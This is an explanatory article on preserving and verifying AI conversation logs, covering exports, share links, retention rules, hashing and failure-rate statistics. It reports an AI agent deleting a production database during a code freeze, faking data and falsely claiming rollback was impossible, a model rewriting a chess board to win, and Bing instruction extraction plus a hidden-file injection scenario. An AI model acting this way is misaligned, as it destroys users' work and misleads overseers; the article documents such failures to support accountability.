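# Documenting AI failures honestly: how users share and preserve conversation logs as evidence

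## What a conversation log contains and why users' records matter

A conversation log is the stored record of an exchange between a person and an AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software on a user's instructions). People who use these systems every day run into failures that the developers' tests missed, and the log is usually their only evidence. Some users post a few screenshots, while others publish a transcript (the readable text of the conversation) or give the complete log to a reporter or researcher. These records often contain less of the exchange than they seem to, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

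### What goes into one answer

A language model, the program at the centre of a chatbot, works by continuing a text. For each reply, the product assembles one long document and the model predicts what comes next in it, although the chat window looks like two parties taking turns. The user's latest message may be a small part of that document.

A conversation usually begins with the system prompt, instructions that the company behind the product has written and that the user normally does not see. In an early example from February 2023, several people got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to output its instructions. Their versions closely matched, which Willison (2023), in *Bing*, took as a sign that the text was real and not invented by the model. The instructions allowed up to three web searches per turn, told the chatbot not to reveal its codename, Sydney, and asked for responses that were "positive,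 interesting, entertaining and engaging". Willison wondered, half in jest, whether that last line explained some of the chatbot's odd behaviour, an explanation that the visible chat alone would not have suggested.

The product also feeds the earlier messages of the same conversation back to the model with each new question, so a transcript that starts at the fortieth message leaves out thirty-nine that helped to shape the answer. Many products also add memory, which consists of notes stored from previous conversations. Bing had none in 2023. When a Reddit user asked it to recall their last session, its output was a claim that it kept every conversation, followed by an empty box. Replit, whose coding agent builds apps, now lists "agent memory" among the things it saves with a project. This memory covers the project's architecture and the user's preferences. Two people who type the same question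 can therefore be giving the model quite different text.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers may show this reasoning in full, show a summary, or withhold it. Even the full reasoning is generated text, like the answer, and may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

The model may also make tool calls, which are requests for other software to search the web, run a command or change a file, and the results go into the document too. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published Bing's instructions, asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, the reply mentioned his recent tweets and called him a potential threat. The transcript in Willison's post shows two searches just before the reply, one of them for von Hagen's name. Without those two lines, a reader could easily mistake the reply for a grudge from an earlier conversation. The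 transcript does not include the text that the searches returned.

The answer comes last. For each word or word fragment, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Engineers call this sampling, and because of it the same document can produce a different answer on a second try.

A session file is the log that a coding agent or similar tool usually writes on the user's own machine, though this varies between products.

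| Part of the exchange | On the user's screen | In a session file | Held by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rarely | Depends on the tool | Yes |
| Earlier messages | Yes | Yes | Yes, until deletion |
| Stored memory | Often in a settings page, seldom beside the answer it affected | Sometimes | Yes, unless the tool keeps it locally |
| User's message | Yes | Yes | Yes, until deletion |
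| Reasoning | Sometimes, often as a summary | Depends on the tool | Yes, where the provider keeps it |
| Tool calls and their results | Often a one-line notice | Usually in detail | Whatever passed through the model |
| Answer | The one drawn | The one drawn | The one drawn |
| Exact model version and sampling settings | A product name at most | Often the model's name | Yes |

When the failure is something an agent did, the session file is far better evidence than a screenshot because it records the command the agent ran as well as the agent's later description of it.

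### Why developers' own records are not enough

A developer's staff test a product with conversations they think of. After the first week of public testing, Microsoft conceded in *The new Bing & Edge* that improving such a product "can't be done solely in the lab".

Even a developer who hears of a failure may be unable to reproduce it. Suppose a prompt goes wrong in 2% of tries. The chance of seeing no failure in twenty tries is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so an engineer who sees none has learned little. A retry from a partial record is even weaker evidence because it lacks the stored memory and earlier messages, and the model may have changed since. Anthropic had this kind of trouble with users' complaints about its coding agent in early 2026.

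Companies also choose what they publish about themselves. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024 and has since studied one user's full transcript, argues that they favour material that makes them look in control. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* sets his warning beside a post that OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the post's subtitle announced a cut of 65–80% in responses that fell short of the company's standard. With the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive had claimed, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Adler's suspicion seems reasonable, but OpenAI could estimate a rate because it knows the total from which the failures came, while a user with one log can show only that something happened at least once.

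Many such reports together can support more conclusions than a single report can. Zhang, Dai and colleagues used users' public bug reports to study engineering defects in three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI).

### The Bing conversations of February 2023

Microsoft launched the new Bing, a search engine with a chat feature, in February 2023. According to Microsoft (2023), its technology included OpenAI's GPT-4. On 23 November 2022, before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had turned rude and had answered a threat to report it with "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a chat feature under that codename in India since late 2020 but did not comment on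 Gupta's exchange. Ben Schmidt, who works on data visualisation and drew attention to the thread three months later, remarked that the service representative who answered Gupta had no idea what was going on. Gupta had taken the record to the right company, but nothing public suggests that it reached anyone who could act on it.

In February, a Reddit user published screenshots in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and ended with "You have not been a good user." Willison first thought the exchange looked like a prank, but decided it was real because it matched other people's examples and the account's history looked ordinary. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that a growing number of people were describing insults from the chatbot.

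Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen such screenshots going around. On 14 February he spent about two hours testing the chatbot himself. Its messages declared love for him and, Fortune (2023) reported, claimed that his spouse did not love him. The *Times* published the full transcript, some 10,000 words, on its website, which let other people disagree with Roose about its meaning. In March, McGregor (2023) interpreted the same log in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* as something close to improvised theatre, where each party builds on what the other offers. A handful of screenshots would not have supported that interpretation or allowed anyone to test it.

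Microsoft's first-week post attributed the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model tended to pick up the user's tone. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), internal tests had not prepared the company for this. The explanation fits Roose's two-hour conversation. It fits the reply to von Hagen less well, because his question reads like an opening message. However, Willison reprinted only that question and answer, so we don't know what came before them.

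On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five exchanges per session and fifty per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft then raised the limits in steps, reaching 30 per session and 300 per day by 1 June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Microsoft credited users' feedback for the change and also had its own usage data, so it is uncertain how much the published transcripts contributed, but the first limit came a day after Roose's article.

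Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." He may be right, and Gupta's complaint, if authentic, came from outside a lab.

### The deleted Replit database of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he posted daily about it from 13 July, and on 17 July complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He then posted what appeared to be screenshots of a chat in which the agent admitted to deleting the live production database during a freeze on all changes. By SaaStr's own account, the database held 1,206 executive records and more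 than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters to leave the code alone.

Some claims in the screenshots are much better supported than others. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion on 20 July. The screenshots also include the agent's claim that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin believed this at first, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* reported that a rollback worked when he tried one. Fortune (2025) quoted another message, "I destroyed months of work in seconds", but by SaaStr's account the building had taken nine days. Only the agent's own output supports its explanation that it "panicked" at empty query results. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders could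 not check what had happened. The outlet also doubted that "production" was the right word for a quickly built experiment. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the data.

Others repeated the agent's false claim as fact. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, mentions "permanent data loss".

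Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. NDTV reported that he promised a refund and a postmortem. He also promised separate databases for development and live use, and a mode for planning without changing code. Replit released a test version of the separate databases the same month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, and later announced the planning mode. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes a recovery path for each database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

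According to the documentation that The Stack quoted, a rollback also reverts the conversation with the agent, so a user who repairs the damage first may lose the log of how it happened. Public posts can disappear too. Days after Lemkin's case, a user of Google's Gemini CLI wrote on the code-hosting site GitHub about a similar loss of data, in a post that ITPro already called "now-deleted".

Replit's changes applied only to its own product. In April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). That summary is also AI-generated, and given the Replit entry, its details should be checked against a second source.

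### Complete evidence, privacy and harm

Without Lemkin's prompts, the cause of the deletion remained uncertain. A full session file might have settled the question, but it might also have contained entries about some of the 1,206 executives, who had no say in his experiment. Roose's transcript covers his marriage, although his spouse took no part in the conversation. A more complete log is easier for other people to check, but it is also more likely to expose information about someone who never agreed to appear in it.

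Publishing a complete log can also spread harm. Willison printed the wording that had drawn out Bing's hidden instructions along with the result, so readers could use it to verify the claim or to repeat the attack. That attack exposed only a search engine's list of rules. When a log shows a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, the part that proves the failure can also help someone do damage, but if the publisher cuts it, readers have to take the claim on trust.

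## Saving a record and showing that it is genuine

A user's actions in the first hour or so after a failure largely determine how much readers of the log have to take on trust. Later, the conversation may have continued, the product may have switched to another model, and some tools will have begun to delete the record.

### The order of work

1. Stop the agent if it is still running, and send nothing more. Asking the model why it did something, or trying the prompt again, adds to the text that the model works from. If nothing is getting worse, repairs can wait too, since a rollback in Replit also reverts the conversation. Even an idle session can change. According to Anthropic, since 30 October 2026 Claude Code has summarised very long conversations that sit idle in the VS Code editor or the desktop app, and the model may continue from the summary.

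2. Save the whole conversation. With a coding agent, this means copying the session file to another folder. A chatbot user should request an export the same day, because according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* the file can take up to seven days to arrive and the download link expires after 24 hours. Anyone using ChatGPT's temporary mode has to save the chat before leaving it, because OpenAI offers no way to reopen an unsaved one from the history.

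3. Take screenshots while the export is on its way. Start at the first message, overlap each picture with the one before, and include the address bar and the model's name where the product displays it. Screenshots can't replace the export, and researchers have had to set aside logs that users saved only as images.

4. Write down the date, time and time zone, the product, the model's name and any settings such as the level of reasoning. Copy out the custom instructions (standing preferences that the product adds to every conversation) and whatever the memory page holds. ChatGPT's export includes custom instructions, OpenAI says, but a user who edits them before requesting it may end up saving the wrong version. Note also how many attempts came before the failure.

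5. Store an untouched original. For an export this is the ZIP file exactly as it arrived, with a second copy on another device. Add the files that the user had uploaded to the chat, because according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* Claude's export leaves them out. The ZIP covers the whole account and a session file may contain passwords, so both need a private place.

6. Crop, redact and annotate only copies. Leave the conversation in the account as well, since the provider's version is the one that the user could not have edited.

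### Four kinds of record

| Record | What it captures | How it can disappear | How someone could fake it | How it misleads even when real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The screen as the user saw it, with layout and warnings | The post comes down, or the phone breaks | By editing the picture, or the web page beforehand | No earlier messages, settings or failed attempts |
| Share link | The visible messages, on the provider's own site | The user deletes the link, the chat or the account, or a time limit runs out | With difficulty, apart from a look-alike web address | May show one reply from a long chat, without files, tool results or instructions |
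| Export | The account's saved conversations in machine-readable form | The download link expires, and chats deleted earlier never reach it | By changing a text file | Usually no system prompt, and sometimes no uploaded files |
| Session file | Messages, commands and their results | The tool deletes it on a schedule | By changing a text file | Nothing that happened outside the tool, such as the user's own edits |

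### Screenshots and the AI Overviews of May 2024

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, model-written summaries in its search results, to everyone in the United States. Within about a week, people were posting screenshots of bad overviews. Some showed advice to put glue on pizza or eat a rock a day, which Quartz traced to Reddit forums and satirical news sites. In its reply, *AI Overviews*, Google acknowledged that people had shared odd and erroneous overviews, "along with a very large number of faked screenshots".

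That phrase gives no count or total. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* nevertheless reported that Google had called most of the screenshots fake, which is a stronger claim. Quartz listed as real an overview that told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. That example needs checking before anyone repeats it, because Google also said that some of the fakes had implied dangerous results.

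Faking a conversation takes very little skill. In early 2023, MakeUseOf said it took five minutes and some basic Photoshop, and published a real and a fake ChatGPT conversation side by side. The site advised readers to look for mismatched fonts and misplaced buttons. This catches only clumsy fakes, because anyone can use a browser's built-in developer tools to change the text on a page and then take a screenshot in which every font is correct.

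MakeUseOf also suggested running the query again. If the odd answer returns, the screenshot becomes much more believable. Failing to reproduce the answer is much weaker evidence that the screenshot is fake. It was even weaker in this case because Google had meanwhile cut back its AI answers on sensitive topics such as news and health, so a real overview could disappear between the screenshot and the test.

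Only Google could compare the pictures with its own records, and it stood to benefit if many of them were fake. Its admission that some overviews were real is therefore better evidence than its statement about the rest. A user who finds something similar can ask another person to run the same search within minutes, on their own device, and save the result. Two independent records from the same hour are hard to dismiss. A screen recording started before the user types the query also helps, though a determined forger could stage one.

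### Can anyone doctor a share link?

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and share links of conversations in which AI systems appeared to secretly pursue their own goals. Screenshots could show agents that run outside a chat window, and people often posted them with an explanation. Share links provided longer conversations and, the researchers wrote, "cannot be doctored or faked".

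A shared link opens a page on the provider's server, so the person who shares it can't change the model's words. A forger would need a look-alike site, which readers can detect by checking the web address.

The threatening Gemini reply of November 2024 shows how much a share link can add to a screenshot. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reported that a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was asking Google's chatbot about the challenges facing ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and ended its reply with "Please die. Please." A screenshot alone would have looked like an obvious hoax. But a share link also circulated, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* recorded its address, so readers could view the conversation on Google's own site. Google acknowledged that the reply had violated its policies, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini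 under fire after telling user to 'please die'*. The database's title for the incident still includes "Allegedly", which seems overcautious given the link and Google's admission.

The link could not establish why the model wrote the reply, because a shared page leaves out part of what the model was working from. Someone who wanted to stage a shocking reply could exploit this, and Claude offers the clearest opportunity. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* explains that the shared snapshot excludes attached files and the raw data that the chatbot fetched through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Suppose a user attaches a document telling the model to answer the next question with an insult, and then asks about the weather. If the model complies, the public page shows a harmless question followed by an insult, both authentic. Anthropic sensibly withholds the files to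 protect users' private data, but this also hides the instruction that produced the insult.

Gemini lets users build Gems, versions of the chatbot with their own written instructions. Google includes the Gem's name on a shared page and lets the user choose whether to include the instructions. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that a shared scheduled task omits custom instructions and saved memories. It does not specify whether a shared conversation includes them, so it is safer to assume that they are missing.

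A user can also choose which part of a conversation to share. ChatGPT can limit a link to one response, and Gemini lets users share either a single prompt with its response or the entire chat. Even a link to the entire conversation may cover only one version of it. In most chatbots, a user can edit an earlier message or ask for a new answer, which splits the conversation into branches, and a shared page normally follows one branch. If someone regenerated an answer thirty times and shared the worst one, the link would be genuine but would normally leave out the other answers.

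In the Gemini case, the best evidence against a trick is Google's response. The company could see the full record and had good reason to mention a hidden instruction if it had found one. Most users who post a share link get no such response from the provider. For them, the claim by Shaffer Shane and colleagues holds for the text of the conversation, but what caused that text remains uncertain.

The page can also change or disappear. A ChatGPT user can press "Update link" to put a longer version of the conversation at the same address, and links from company workspaces may include later messages automatically. Deleting the conversation or the account removes the link. According to an older version of Google's help page, Gemini links last six months by default, so one made in November 2024 would have expired in May 2025. According to that version, the link also disappears if the user deletes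 any part of the chat, but according to a newer Google page, it survives the chat's deletion. Neither page is a reliable guide to whether a link will still work.

Someone who wants to cite a shared conversation should therefore save a copy on the day they read it. A reader who continues a shared ChatGPT conversation gets a separate private copy in their own account, and OpenAI says this copy remains after the original link stops working. Claude's public links are view-only, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, so a reader has to save the page another way.

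Anyone who obtains a share link can open it, and search engines have indexed shared chats in the past. If the user only needs to convince an editor or a researcher, Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* describes a better option, which is to invite that person by email to view the snapshot on Anthropic's site. This gives them the main benefit of a share link without making the chat public.

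### Exports and session files

ChatGPT's export is a ZIP file with a viewer for reading the conversations in a browser. The conversations are stored in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of data. OpenAI names the file `conversations.json`, or splits it into several numbered files for a large account. Current exports place these files inside nested folders, according to Epoch AI, a research group with a tool that reads them. At least in older exports, each message also points to the one before it, so a reader can still find the branches that a share link leaves out.

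Plain text is easy to search and analyse, but it is just as easy to alter. A user could open a text file or session file in an ordinary text editor and rewrite the model's answer without leaving a trace.

A checker who has both an export and a share link can compare them. OpenAI's export lists the conversation identifier for each shared link, so the checker can find the shared conversation in the JSON and see whether the wording matches. Where the messages agree, the text is as trustworthy as the shared page. The checker still has to trust the user for details that appear only in the export, such as abandoned branches. If those matter, the checker can watch, in person or by video, as the user opens the conversation in their account and looks through the branches.

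Much of the evidence that can corroborate a coding agent's log is stored outside it. If the log contains a command that deleted a folder, the project's version history, its backups and the hosting company's records should show the loss at the same minute. Someone could forge all of these, but keeping them consistent would be far more work than editing one file.

### How long the records last

The rules below are those of autumn 2026 for personal accounts. Companies change them often, and business accounts follow different ones.

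| Product | Default retention | After the user deletes a chat | Getting a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 30 days for temporary chats | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties | Export from the settings or OpenAI's privacy portal |
| Claude | No fixed limit while the user keeps the chat | Erased within 30 days, with longer periods in some cases | Export from the web or desktop app; the link lasts 24 hours and may work only once |
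| Gemini | 18 months, or up to 72 hours with the "Keep Activity" setting off | Google begins removal at once | Google Takeout, the company's general export tool |
| Claude Code | 30 days for session files on the user's machine | Gone, unless the user has a backup | Copy the file |

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that neither users nor support staff can restore a deleted chat, including chats with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the ChatGPT app. Once the provider has erased its copy too, nobody can confirm a disputed screenshot.

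Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists long exceptions: up to two years for conversations that automated systems flag as violating its usage policy, and five years for data submitted with feedback. A user who clicks the thumbs-down button on a bad reply therefore leaves the company a copy that remains after the chat is deleted. That copy might help confirm the record later, although the user has no direct access to it. People who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface should keep their own logs from the start, because the company deletes those inputs and outputs within 30 days in most cases, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*

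Claude Code's rule surprises people because the files are on their own computers, where they don't expect a company's product to delete them. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period*, tsukuboshi (July 2026) described looking for old conversations and finding none more than a month old. In the dispute over Claude Code earlier that year, January's logs were gone before the user could analyse them.

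The files are in the folder `~/.claude/projects/`, with one file per session, and the setting that controls their life is `cleanupPeriodDays`. Anthropic gives the default as 30 and the minimum as 1, and the program rejects 0. Willison (2025), who had 379 MB of these logs, couldn't find a way to switch the deletion off and recommended this entry in `~/.claude/settings.json`, which postpones it for 274 years:

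```
{
  "cleanupPeriodDays": 99999
}
```

If the user already has a settings file, the line goes with the existing entries. Adding the line doesn't restore deleted files. Sessions that the user started or last continued in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, follow a separate rule. Recent versions of Claude Code keep them indefinitely unless the user or their organisation sets a limit.

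Keeping every session file is risky because the files are unencrypted. If the agent reads a file of passwords, the passwords go into the log, so Anthropic suggests shortening the retention period. Someone who has just seen a failure can instead copy that one session to a safe place and leave the retention setting unchanged.

### Why a retired model cannot be run again

A saved log contains text but not the model that produced it. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up each model, on servers that they or their partners control. When a company withdraws a version, users lose access to it, and nobody can rebuild it from their logs. For example, nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI can ask the February 2023 version of Bing the questions that Roose asked it.

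The model can change without the user noticing. On 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and moved Pro and Max subscribers who had selected Fable 5.1 to the new version, with a command for switching back. A user who saw a failure on 8 November and tried to reproduce it on 10 November could easily have been testing a different model. Repeat tests are therefore best run in the first few days, after the original record is saved, in a new conversation and with the model's name written down each time.

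Open-weight models are the exception, since their developers publish the weights and anyone can keep a copy. If the user also saves the full input and the sampling settings, another person may be able to reproduce the answer, although differences in hardware and software can still change a few words.

### Hashes and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives 64 characters. Take a text file that contains only this sentence, with no full stop and no line break at the end:

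The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog

The SHA-256 hash of a file containing only the text "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins `d7a8fbb307d78094`. Adding a full stop changes the hash to one that begins `ef537f25c895bfa7`, with no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A computer can calculate a file's hash in a moment, using `shasum -a 256` on a Mac, `sha256sum` on Linux, or `Get-FileHash` in Windows PowerShell, each followed by the file's name.

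A hash that stays on the user's computer proves nothing to anyone else, because a person who alters the file can compute a new one. The user has to send the hash to someone else soon after saving the file. For example, a user might save an export on 3 March and send its hash to a timestamping service, keeping the export itself private. The service joins the hash to the current time and adds a digital signature, which only the service can produce but anyone can check. When the user publishes the file on 10 June, a reader can compute its hash, compare it with the one in the service's statement and check the signature. Adding even a full stop to the file after 3 March would have changed its hash. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the file has not changed since 3 March, unless the service lied or someone stole its signing key.

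RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines this exchange. OpenTimestamps, a free tool, reduces the need to trust a single service by anchoring hashes in Bitcoin's public transaction record. Emailing the hash to a journalist or posting it publicly can also show that the record existed by then, if people trust the journalist or the site.

A timestamp establishes only the date. A hoaxer could have written the whole conversation in a text editor on 2 March, and it would pass every check. The hoaxer could also have timestamped ten versions and published whichever proved most useful. A timestamp is useful when the argument is about timing, for example when a company claims that a user changed the log after the company replied publicly. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney had an informal timestamp in its date on Microsoft's forum, which rules out copying from the headlines of February 2023.

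Redacting a record changes its hash, so the published copy no longer matches the original. The simplest remedy is to have someone readers trust compare the two. Technically minded users can instead hash each message separately, with some random text added, and timestamp the list of hashes. They can then reveal only some of the messages, and readers can still check those against the list. Without the random text, a reader could guess a short withheld message, such as a person's name, and test the guess against its hash.

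### Proof from the provider's server

Evidence that the conversation took place has to involve the provider. The company could sign each transcript, along with the date and exact model version, as a timestamping service signs a hash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions such a signature in its export instructions. The email announcing an export is no substitute, because even if the company's mail server signs the email, the signature does not cover the linked file.

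A recording of the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can prove what the chatbot said only to that user. When a browser connects to ChatGPT, the server proves its identity, and both sides then agree on secret keys that protect everything they send. Because the user's computer holds the same keys as the server, it could later forge messages that look exactly as if the server had sent them. A share link avoids this problem because each reader makes a new connection and receives the text directly from the server.

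TLSNotary, an open-source project named after TLS, the protocol behind these connections, adds a third computer, the notary. The user's machine and the notary each hold part of the key, so neither can invent a server message alone. The user's machine must commit to the data it received before it learns enough to forge anything, and the notary signs this commitment without reading the text. The user can later reveal all or selected parts of the conversation, with proof that they match what the server sent.

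For now this method suits specialists, because it needs extra software, it slows the connection, and a provider can refuse connections it regards as automated. Readers must also trust that the notary is independent, because a user who secretly runs the notary can fake the proof. The user can't notarise a connection that has already closed, but they can reopen the saved conversation and notarise that while the provider still has it.

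Like a share link, even a flawless proof certifies the text but doesn't show why the model produced it. This problem is worse with a provider's API, where the user sends the whole history with each request and can include earlier "answers" that the model never gave. Covering only the final reply would hide these invented answers, so the proof has to cover the request too.

Automatically signing every transcript would also remove a protection that users have now. If a thief publishes someone's private chats today, the victim can say that the text is fake, and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise. Signing a conversation only when its owner asks would avoid most of this harm, and users who want to prove a failure would not have to publish a link.

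## Describing the failure accurately

A verified log shows what text appeared on the screen. People who publish one often want to claim more, such as that the model fails this way all the time, that it has become worse, or that last week's update caused the problem. These claims can all be wrong even if the log is accurate, because each needs evidence that one conversation can't contain.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

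Suppose a tenant uploads a lease, asks a chatbot to list the notice periods in it, and gets a list that includes a clause the lease does not contain. The table uses made-up numbers to show what the tenant would need for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A sentence the evidence would support |
|---|---|---|
| It occurred | The original record, and the lease to compare it with | "On 5 October the chatbot listed a clause that is not in the lease." |
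| It recurs | New attempts with the same input, all of them counted | "It invented a clause in 3 of 20 new attempts." |
| It is more frequent than before, or than in another system | The same test on both, with enough attempts to tell them apart | "The new version invented a clause in 21 of 140 attempts, the old one in 7 of 140." |
| It has a particular cause | Tests that change the suspected cause and nothing else | "With memory switched off, the count fell from 21 in 140 to 4 in 140." |

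Even a claim that something happened needs care when an agent is involved. Lemkin's screenshots were good evidence that Replit's agent had said a rollback was impossible, but not that it actually was.

Most users can honestly stop after showing that a failure recurs. Making comparisons or identifying causes takes far more work, and it may be impossible to compare a model with an older version that is no longer available. In the dispute over Claude Code in early 2026, the user's data were sound, and the disagreement was over what explained them.

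### What an honest report states

- The full prompt and everything before it in the conversation, with any custom instructions, memory and uploaded files. If some of this has to stay private, the report should mention the gap.
- What the user was trying to get. "I wanted to see if it would insult me" changes how a reader takes an insult.
- The number of attempts, including the ones that went well.
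- What the user cut, reordered or reworded, marked at the place where it happened.
- What the user observed, separately from what they infer.
- Any interest the reporter has, such as a competing product, a legal claim, a newsletter to sell or a strong prior belief about AI.

The exact prompt matters because small changes can alter the result, so a paraphrase may describe a different test. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models tried to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Introducing the answers as part of "a community-college biology final" significantly lowered the best model's accuracy, while calling them "a written survey" did not. Adding one sentence about writers adapting to their audience raised another model's accuracy by 21 points.

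Lee is an independent researcher, and the paper is a good model for others without an institution. Lee prints the three answers with their original grammar, dates the tests to 12–14 July 2026, and explains that six of the 1,081 sessions are missing from the analysis because they contained duplicated responses. Lee also discloses that AI tools used in the study made several confident errors, which human checks caught, and warns that three texts on one topic can't show how common the problem is.

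Keeping observation apart from inference is harder, because ordinary verbs such as "lied" already include an interpretation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a study of models that cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is a clear observation. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly. Similarly, "the answer was false" is safer than "the chatbot lied", because deception requires that the system had accurate information and misled the user anyway.

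### Attempts, rates and intervals

The tenant opens 20 new conversations, uploads the same lease with the same question each time, and finds an invented clause in 3 of the answers. The tenant leaves the original failure out of the count because it prompted the test. The observed rate is 3 in 20, or 15%.

The denominator, here 20, is the number of attempts from which the failures came. With one this small, the true rate could be quite different from 15%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates that fit the result reasonably well, and the method behind it should capture the true rate about 95% of the time. For small counts, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

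```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval is (0.246 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or about 5% to 36%. A simpler textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.6% to 30.6%, but a failure rate can't be negative. That formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

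If 60 new attempts produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of producing no failures in 60 attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. A Wilson calculator gives 6%, because it allows for error at both ends of the range.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Twenty questions in one chat don't count as twenty attempts, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for later ones. Lee's models matched three texts in each session, and for a similar reason Lee compared their scores with chance by session. The tenant should also decide beforehand how many attempts to make and what counts as a failure. Someone who stops as soon as a failure appears will overstate the failure rate. The interval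 accounts only for chance variation, so the result applies only to this lease, this question and this version of the model.

If the tenant posts only the worst of the 20 answers, readers see an invented clause and no sign of the 17 correct lists. A chatbot that fails once in 20 attempts could produce the same post as one that fails 19 times. Even if the true failure rate is only 5%, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure. The tenant can fix most of this problem by writing "3 of 20" beside the screenshot.

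Comparing two systems takes more trials than people expect. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked three language models to explain another program's plainly wrong decisions. Two models each justified the wrong decision in 16 of 20 cases (80%), and Gemini did so in 19 of 20 (95%). The researchers rightly declined to rank them, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test). To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 15%, a tester needs roughly 140 attempts with each version. Few people will do that by hand. A script that uses the provider's programming interface is faster, but it may lack the chat product's system prompt and memory, in which case it tests something slightly different.

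### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

After a failure, many users ask the model why it failed. The model generates its reply as new text based on the conversation so far, including the user's complaint. The Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked" is an explanation people often give for accidents.

Researchers have studied such explanations by creating errors whose cause they know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Similarly, participants in experiments from the 1970s confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones.

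A self-critical explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. After each matching test, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the models why they had chosen as they did. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 cases, but in the basic version of the test it had the lowest accuracy (23%) and the highest average confidence (88%). For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when they were wrong, so asking "are you sure?" would not have helped much either.

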